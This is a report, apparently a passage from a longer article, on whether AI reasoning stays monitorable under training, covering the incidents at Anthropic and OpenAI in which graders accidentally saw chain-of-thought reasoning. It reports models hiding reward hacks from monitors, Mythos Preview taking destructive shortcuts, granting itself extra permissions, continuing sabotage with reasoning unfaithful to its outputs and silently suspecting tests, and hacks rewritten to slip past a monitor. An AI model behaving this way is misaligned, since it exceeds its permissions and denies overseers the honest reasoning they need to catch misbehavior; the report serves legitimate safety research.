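The unreadable run had by far the highest score for informative reasoning. The reward uses the model's own probabilities, so a code that only the model can use counts as informative. Anwar and colleagues suggest using another model's probabilities instead, but didn't try it. The χ² penalty in the October paper addresses the same problem. However, none of that paper's tests rewarded the model for misleading a monitor while the penalty was applied, so they don't show whether the penalty would still work in that case.

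Even readable information can be irrelevant. For any property *v* of the output, such as whether a program cheats,

*I*(*o*; *z* | *x*) = *I*(*v*; *z* | *x*) + *I*(*o*; *z* | *v*, *x*)

The first term on the right is the information the monitor needs. The second is all other information in the reasoning about the output, such as its wording or variable names. Training could raise the total by raising only the second term. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *Learning to Be Monitored*, where they train models to disclose what influenced them.

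The objective also compares only responses to the same prompt, so it gives the model little reason to disclose an influence that affects all of them equally. In the earlier hiring example, suppose the model recommends Tim every time because he is a man. Every chain of thought leads to the same recommendation, so naming the real reason earns no extra reward. The objective works better for exposing choices that vary between attempts, such as whether to hack.

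### Training a model to name the influence

A developer can target influences of this kind by comparing prompts with and without them. Fu and colleagues built pairs of prompts in which one version added a fact, a suggested answer, or pressure to deceive or underperform. They then trained three small or medium-sized models to describe, in their reasoning, the role the addition played. In two of their methods, the model learned from a copy of itself that had received extra guidance on what to disclose. The third method was reinforcement learning with a monitor in the reward.

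The third method used separate judgments of whether the output did what the addition called for and whether the reasoning gave the addition as the reason. The model earned +4 if both were true, 0 if neither was, and −2 if only one was. In the experiments where models learned to hide hacks, they earned reward when the monitor flagged nothing, whereas here they earned the most when they were caught. So putting a monitor in the reward doesn't always teach evasion, and much depends on which verdict is rewarded.

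After training, the average monitorability score rose in all 27 combinations of method, model and monitor, with gains ranging from almost nothing to 31 points out of 100. Fu and colleagues also checked a stricter version of the score, because a monitor may flag cases in which the addition made no difference. Suppose a model gives a suggested answer 80% of the time with the suggestion and 40% without it, and the monitor flags 60% of those answers. The suggestion caused about half of those answers, and the monitor may have caught anywhere from a fifth to all of that half, depending on which answers it flagged. The usual score uses the best case, but scores still rose in 26 of the 27 combinations under the worst case.

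In one clear example of revelation, the prompt is a question about how to advertise an app that claims to protect privacy but collects its users' data, with the added detail that the product manager's promotion depends on downloads. Before training, one model reasoned that it must refuse to deceive anyone, then recommended advertising privacy and security. After training, it made the same recommendation but stated in its reasoning that it was doing so for the sake of downloads. The monitors almost never caught the first version but caught the second every time.

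Training with this reward could make misbehavior more common as well as easier to spot, because a model that openly decides to deceive, and does, earns +4, while one that quietly declines earns 0. Fu and colleagues also didn't test whether the models stayed monitorable when told to conceal their reasons.

Yan and Hewitt found a way to encourage a model to disclose a hack without using a monitor or knowing the hack in advance. They first trained a model on a flawed reward, then showed a second model some of the first model's outputs and their scores. The second model proposed eight descriptions of what the reward favored, and they kept the one that most helped an untrained model score well. They then repeated the training with this description in half of the prompts, but updated the model as if the description hadn't been there. This taught the model to state the goal on its own.

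The monitor's average recall rose from 18% to 85%, while hacking fell only from 87% to 79%, so the method mostly made the model reveal its hacking rather than hack less. On the coding task, the reasoning now contained statements such as "We need to produce buggy solution." False positives also rose, even for models trained on the correct reward, especially on a task in which the model had to compare two answers. The method also produces descriptions of the reward, which may matter more than the monitoring because a developer could use them to fix the reward. According to one description, the reward favored responses written by Gemini regardless of their quality.

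### The rule against training on reasoning

These results conflict with the absolute rule that developers should never train on a model's reasoning. The October objective computes a reward from the chain of thought, and in several tests the reasoning became more revealing. A developer who strictly followed the rule couldn't use this objective, even to repair a model whose reasoning was no longer informative.

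The narrower advice from 2025 still holds, because neither Baker and colleagues nor Korbak and colleagues ruled out all training on reasoning. Anwar and colleagues present their training stage as an extension of current practices that protect the chain of thought, which seems right. Their objective rewards a model for including information, whereas a penalty for suspicious reasoning rewards it for leaving information out, so a developer could use the objective and still avoid the penalty.

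But the evidence doesn't yet meet the condition Baker and colleagues set, a way to apply strong pressure without teaching models to hide their intentions. The researchers deliberately induced each failure they repaired, and they used models far less capable than the current frontier. They leave open whether the gains would survive later training or new pressure to evade a monitor, so a developer who adds the stage and then goes back to ordinary reinforcement learning could lose the benefit.

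Training on an estimate of how informative the reasoning is also makes that estimate less useful as a warning that a monitor is failing. When Anwar and colleagues trained a model against a monitor on the Python problems, the estimate closely tracked the monitor's accuracy, with an average correlation of 0.84. When they added the estimate to the reward, the correlation fell to 0.19, perhaps partly because the estimate and the accuracy then both stayed high and varied less. A developer who trains on the estimate still needs another way to test whether monitors can catch misbehavior.

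GPT-6 Astra's decline would be a harder test than any of these, because it arose in a production model and came mostly from reasoning that was too short. Researchers could apply the objective to such a model, hold the length of its reasoning fixed, then reward the model for evading a new monitor. If the monitor still caught more than before, developers would have a much stronger reason to train on the chain of thought.

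## What AI developers do, and what accidental grading showed

OpenAI and Anthropic both try to keep a model's reasoning from affecting its rewards, and they seem to have published more on this subject than other frontier developers. In the spring of 2026, each reported that it had accidentally let this happen while training models it had since released. These accidents are the closest thing to a test of what grading the chain of thought does at production scale.

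### What the companies say they do

OpenAI gave its reason for the rule in a post that its president, Brockman (2026), shared in May. The company called chain-of-thought monitors "a key layer of defense" and wrote that it avoids penalizing misaligned reasoning during reinforcement learning. Despite this intention, a grader that reads the reasoning can lower the reward for it without being instructed to.

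OpenAI has since published initial guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, in September 2026. The guidelines include a rule that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A developer can check this by looking at what each grader receives, without guessing how the grader reacts. OpenAI also recommends tuning graders to penalize attempts to hack the testing environment. The graders would then penalize a hack in the model's actions without seeing any plan for it in the model's reasoning.

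OpenAI thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but the company treats that as an aspiration for now. In November it wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment.

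Anthropic set out its policy in *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April with Claude Mythos Preview, a model available only to selected customers. The company doesn't train against any monitoring based on chains of thought or activations, with two exceptions. One was an accident. The other was training Mythos Preview to imitate transcripts from earlier models, because filters with access to the reasoning helped select some of those transcripts. If such a filter discards transcripts with disturbing reasoning, the new model learns only from the rest, even though the filter computes no reward.

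The earlier models had learned from still earlier ones, going back to models that did have some incentive to minimize harmful content in their reasoning. Anthropic says this is the main indirect incentive it knows of.

Anthropic also relies less on the chain of thought than OpenAI does. It has little confidence that any frontier model gives a complete and accurate picture of how it reasons. It makes a weaker claim, close to the argument from necessity, that if a topic doesn't appear legibly in the reasoning, the model probably isn't doing sophisticated step-by-step thinking about it beyond what fits into a single forward pass.

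When Anthropic's monitors find a problem, the company tries to keep the monitor, the test and the training data separate as it fixes it. Researchers build a simple evaluation that recreates the problem and test fixes against it. The training data for the fix come from a third source that resembles neither the evaluation nor what the monitor found. After early versions of Mythos Preview took destructive shortcuts and gave themselves extra permissions, Anthropic added training environments that penalize this behavior. Those environments give no reward for completing the task, so a model gains nothing by taking the same shortcut more discreetly. In the coding experiment by Baker and colleagues, by contrast, a hack that the model didn't mention still earned the full task reward.

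Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI seem to have published no comparable statement of what their graders may read. Google DeepMind researchers helped write the 2025 position paper, but they signed it as individuals, and the Frontier Model Forum's advice doesn't describe what any company does. The three companies may have strict internal rules or none. DeepSeek, by contrast, has openly described rewarding R1's reasoning for harmlessness and for keeping to one language.

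### Does anyone train for checkable solutions?

There seems to be no public evidence that a frontier developer has used prover–verifier training, or anything close to it, on a model it released. OpenAI published the main experiments as research. The closest practices have other aims. DeepSeek's language reward makes reasoning more readable but doesn't test whether a weaker model can tell right answers from wrong ones. OpenAI's confession training teaches a model to report its own violations but doesn't make its work easier to check.

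Some of Anthropic's new environments also train candor. They start from transcripts with misbehavior already written in, and the model learns to admit what went wrong and avoid making it worse. This should help users who rely on the model's account of its own work, but it does little for a mathematician who wants a proof she can follow.

The lack of published evidence is only weak evidence that nobody runs a prover–verifier stage, because a company could do so without outsiders knowing. Anthropic redacted passages of its report to protect intellectual property, and OpenAI keeps the scale of its reinforcement learning secret.

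Anthropic's tests suggest one place where such a stage might help. When the company ran a key component of its training monitor on known reward hacks, the component detected about 90% of them well enough to raise a serious alarm. One hack it didn't reliably detect was stating a wrong answer so confidently that a grader model accepted it. A sneaky prover does much the same thing, and the 2024 game was meant to train verifiers to resist it.

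### Anthropic's three exposures

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes three occasions on which Claude models' reasoning reached the system that scored them. With Claude Opus 4, this seems to have happened because Anthropic was unclear about whether it wanted to avoid training on the chain of thought at all. METR and Anthropic later clarified what had happened. With Claude Opus 4.6, a technical error exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end of training. Anthropic noticed the error and reported it in the model's system card.

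The third exposure was much larger. In about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes (complete attempts at a task), an error gave the reward code access to the chain of thought. The same error had affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, so Anthropic had caught the tiny exposure in Opus 4.6 but missed a bigger one there. Anthropic writes that it identified errors in its training processes while developing Mythos Preview, but doesn't explain how it found this one.

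The 8% figure counts episodes in which the reward code could read the reasoning, whether or not the reasoning changed the reward. If the code only compares the last number in a response with the known answer, adding the chain of thought to its input makes no difference, as long as the answer still comes last. But in some cases the reward code included preference models, which may well give a lower score when the text contains an unpleasant remark. Anthropic doesn't say how much of the 8% involved preference models.

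The exposure was also uneven, occurring only in tasks that use a computer's graphical interface, in office work, and in a small set of science and engineering environments. If these areas made up 16% of all episodes, for instance, the error would have affected half of the episodes in them. An average over all of training can therefore understate the pressure on a model in one kind of work.

### What Anthropic's tests could detect

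Anthropic doesn't know whether the error significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning. Anthropic thinks it plausible that the model became somewhat better at reasoning opaquely or at keeping secrets, and it has tests for both abilities. It doesn't report comparing the model with a version trained without the error.

To test for opaque reasoning, Anthropic replaced Mythos Preview's thinking on mathematics problems with a paraphrase. The model did just as well, which is good evidence that in mathematics it doesn't hide useful information in its exact choice of words. But the test can't detect omissions. If the model's reasoning leaves out that it guessed the answer from a hint, the paraphrase leaves this out too, and the score stays the same.

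Anthropic tested secret-keeping by asking models to complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. On one test, SHADE-Arena, the success rate for transcripts with long chains of thought rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic calls this a modest but notable change in the model's ability to control its reasoning. On a second test, which Anthropic thinks is closer to how its staff use the model, Mythos Preview did slightly better or slightly worse than Opus, depending on the setting.

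These tests could also understate how well a model can keep secrets. The secret task is written in the prompt, so the model may be more likely to mention it than a goal of its own. A variant trained to comply with harmful requests did no better, but the model can probably tell that it is being tested, so Anthropic can't rule out that it underperformed for some other reason.

A more basic problem is that SHADE-Arena measures whether a model can hide something when told to, while grading the chain of thought might change what a model mentions when nobody has asked it to hide anything. A model could stop writing "this looks wrong, but I'll do it anyway" and still be very bad at carrying out a secret task.

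### Can the error explain Mythos Preview's unfaithful reasoning?

The error might seem to explain other findings about Mythos Preview. In one test, Anthropic had models continue work whose earlier steps had already compromised AI research in small ways. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* reports that Mythos Preview actively continued compromising the research 7% of the time, down from 12% for an earlier version, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6 and 4% for Sonnet 4.6. When Mythos Preview did continue, its outputs were much more likely than the other models' to be unfaithful to its reasoning.

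Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* also reports that in about 29% of transcripts from behavioral testing, interpretability tools indicated that Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested, without writing this in its reasoning.

But the same error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, the models in the first comparison. Anthropic gives the 8% figure only for Mythos Preview, so it's unclear whether the other two had the same exposure. If they did, exposure alone can't explain why Mythos Preview behaved differently, but if they had less, it might be part of the explanation. The models also differ in many other ways, including capability.

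It also matters whether the reasoning or the output was misleading. If the reasoning stated a plan that the output concealed, a monitor reading the reasoning could still have caught the model. A grader that penalized such plans would tend to remove them from the reasoning, so this pattern would be a slightly surprising result of accidental grading. Innocent reasoning followed by sabotage would be a much more expected result. The unspoken suspicion of being tested does resemble what one would expect from grading the reasoning, but recognizing a test takes very little thought, and a model might not have written it down even without grading.

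A reader of Redwood Research's post suggested comparing different kinds of work within one model. If the exposure gave Mythos Preview more control over its reasoning, that control might be greater in the affected areas, such as office work, than in software engineering. Because these kinds of work differ in other ways, one would also want to check whether an unaffected model shows the same gap. The comparison could still miss real damage if obfuscation spreads between tasks, as Hadida and colleagues found it can, because the damage could then be equally large in both areas. Retraining the model without the error would be more convincing, but far more expensive.

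Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks that Claude models write out less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models, largely because Anthropic's training in effect optimizes against the chain of thought. Claude models don't distinguish sharply between their private thinking and their output, and sometimes think in the output, so ordinary training on outputs probably affects the reasoning too. The examples Anthropic uses to start off a model's reasoning might also include cases where a model clearly took something into account without mentioning it. Greenblatt doesn't think accidental grading is the main cause, though he offers all this as a guess. If he is right, fixing that error won't make Claude's reasoning much more open.

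### OpenAI's accident

In the same post about Anthropic, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for seemingly keeping its models' reasoning free of such pressure. Soon afterwards, OpenAI disclosed that it had also accidentally graded some chains of thought.

The graders were language models that scored transcripts, and their scores contributed to the reward. During part of the training of several recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant, the transcripts included the model's reasoning. OpenAI discovered this when it scanned earlier training runs with a new system that automatically detects training on the chain of thought. In the post that Brockman shared, the company called the amount of such training "limited". Redwood Research cites a figure of 1.5% of trajectories for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

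| Model | Published share | What received the reasoning | How the developer found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, smaller error | Under 0.01% of samples | Oversight signal | Not explained |
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 8% of reinforcement learning episodes | Reward code, sometimes preference models | Not explained |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% of trajectories | Language-model graders | Automated scan of past runs |

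"Samples", "episodes" and "trajectories" probably all mean complete attempts at a task here. Even so, the percentages don't show which company put more pressure on its models' reasoning. A small share of a very long training run can contain more graded reasoning than a large share of a short one, and a grader can have more effect if a few sentences of reasoning change its score a lot.

To investigate the effect, OpenAI compared the scores of the affected graders with those of graders that couldn't see the reasoning, and found no easily measurable difference. It also used the monitorability score from Guan, Wang and colleagues' *Monitoring Monitorability*, which stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. For GPT-5.4 Instant, it reran the training, and the score was again unaffected. This is the best check because it comes closest to comparing the same model with and without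 the error, but OpenAI didn't repeat it for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

OpenAI also ran experiments in which it deliberately graded the chain of thought. In all but one, the grading affected more samples than in any of the released models, and the properties OpenAI examined, such as how confident the reasoning sounded, didn't change substantially. The company concluded that the accidental grading was unlikely to have done much harm to monitorability.

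Training can make a kind of sentence rarer in a model's reasoning even when the model has as little control over that reasoning as The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes. It reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking followed instructions about its reasoning only 0.3% of the time when its chain of thought was 10,000 characters long, about the same as the 0.2% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. In one example, GPT-5.2 noticed that it had written a forbidden word, then used it four more times.

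### How weak can the pressure be and still do harm?

Redwood Research reviewed a draft of OpenAI's analysis and mostly agreed with it. The reviewer calls the evidence moderately strong, because it rules out a huge effect that would have been easy to measure. Learning about the accident had made him more worried about deploying the affected models, and OpenAI's investigation removed about 80% of that extra worry.

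His remaining doubts are about effects too small or too narrow for the tests to detect. Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader penalized only those. In a hypothetical run of 10 million trajectories, the grader would have read the reasoning in 150,000 (1.5%) and penalized it in 150. (The review gives the penalized share as 1.5 in 10,000, but 1.5% of 0.1% is 1.5 in 100,000.) Over the run, the model might learn to stop mentioning the goal. Since nothing else about its reasoning would change, the monitorability score would stay the same.

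OpenAI staff told the reviewer that they thought this scenario was unlikely but couldn't share their reasons. He accepts that they may have read enough transcripts to notice a model that talked about such goals. He estimates about a 3% chance that the accident suppressed mentions of power-seeking or other concerning things. If it did, the chain of thought would probably still reveal an attempt to do damage. But the developer would lose early evidence that the model had bad goals, and the problem could spread to later models that learn from its outputs.

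A weak but widespread effect would also be hard to spot. OpenAI found that graders who saw the reasoning agreed with graders who didn't about as often as two graders who didn't see it agreed when their prompts differed slightly. The reviewer points out that the differently prompted graders might disagree 3% of the time. If so, nobody would notice if seeing the reasoning changed 1% of the scores.

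Whether 1% is enough to matter depends on how much training there was. The reviewer guesses that the whole run involved ten trillion tokens. Taking 1.5% of that for the affected trajectories, and 1% of the result, gives the equivalent of full pressure on the reasoning for 1.5 billion tokens. This assumes that weak pressure on many trajectories has the same effect as strong pressure on proportionally fewer. Theory predicts this for the simplest form of such training with small updates, and he knows of no strong evidence against it. He thinks it plausible that this is more training than was used in almost all research on how quickly monitorability breaks down. OpenAI knows the true size of the run but treats it as commercially sensitive.

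OpenAI's deliberate experiments partly address this worry, since most applied the pressure to more samples than the accident did. But different properties of the reasoning may change at different speeds, so a test of whether reasoning starts to sound more confident is weak evidence about whether a model stops making a rare admission. The reviewer would like OpenAI to run the same experiments on rare admissions.

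His conclusion also depends on trusting OpenAI. After he had seen the draft, the company added answers to his most important questions. He finds the analysis very reasonable, assuming the missing details would support it. Someone who suspected OpenAI of reporting only favorable evidence would not be convinced at all.

### Knowing what every grader reads

To keep graders from seeing the chain of thought, developers must exclude it from the graders' inputs in every training environment. Redwood Research speculates that many groups at Anthropic built environments in parallel, that each group could independently make the mistake of including it, and that nobody was responsible for checking all the environments.

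A simple audit would probably have caught the largest error. If 8% of episodes are affected and someone inspects the exact input to the reward code in 100 random episodes, the chance that none of them shows the error is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. Redwood Research estimates that noticing the problem in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 should have taken one person a few hours. It thinks a couple of weeks' work would have been enough to set up a process that catches most faulty environments before training.

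The same audit would almost certainly have missed the smaller error. That error affected 0.01% of samples, so inspecting 100 samples gives a 1% chance of finding an affected one. A 95% chance requires inspecting about 30,000, which software would have to do. Redwood Research also suggests looking more closely at the end of training, where that error occurred, because this stage may have more influence on the finished model.

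Another check is to change only the reasoning in a finished episode and compute the reward again. If the reward changes, the grading depends on the reasoning. This works well for code that always gives the same score to the same text, but takes more effort with a language model whose scores vary. If scores for the same text vary by about one point and changing the reasoning shifts them by a tenth of a point on average, detecting the difference takes roughly 800 scores for each version. It is easier to confirm that the grader never receives the reasoning than to show that the reasoning doesn't affect its scores.

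On the day of the disclosure, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it was improving real-time detection of chain-of-thought grading, safeguards against accidental grading, and stress tests of monitorability. But an automated detector needs a definition of what counts as grading. It may recognize a reward model that receives the reasoning and still miss a filter that uses the reasoning to select examples for imitation. It will also miss the grading of reasoning that a model writes in its output, because graders are supposed to read the output.

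Other safety arguments rely on the rule. Anthropic had Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts of reward hacks to make the company's training monitor less likely to flag them. When the model had one attempt per transcript, every hack still triggered a serious alarm. When it had up to 50 attempts and could see the monitor's reasoning, about 40% of the hacks fell below the threshold. Anthropic regards the second result as unrealistically pessimistic because it doesn't train its models against this monitor. That is reasonable only if the company knows that no part of the reward depends on the monitor, and it had wrongly believed something similar about the chain of thought.

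Outsiders can't verify any of this from published reports. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) argues that a developer should be able to show, among other things, that training didn't reward a model for subverting its developers and that a monitor would detect subversive reasoning. Apollo, which tests models for deception, wants evaluators to have lasting access inside the companies so they can check such claims.

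OpenAI agreed to a limited version of this in November 2026. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that six people from Apollo will work inside the company for four months, with access to relevant training data and records of how OpenAI intervened in training. Apollo will publish a report on training incentives. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavorable. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but notes that it falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.
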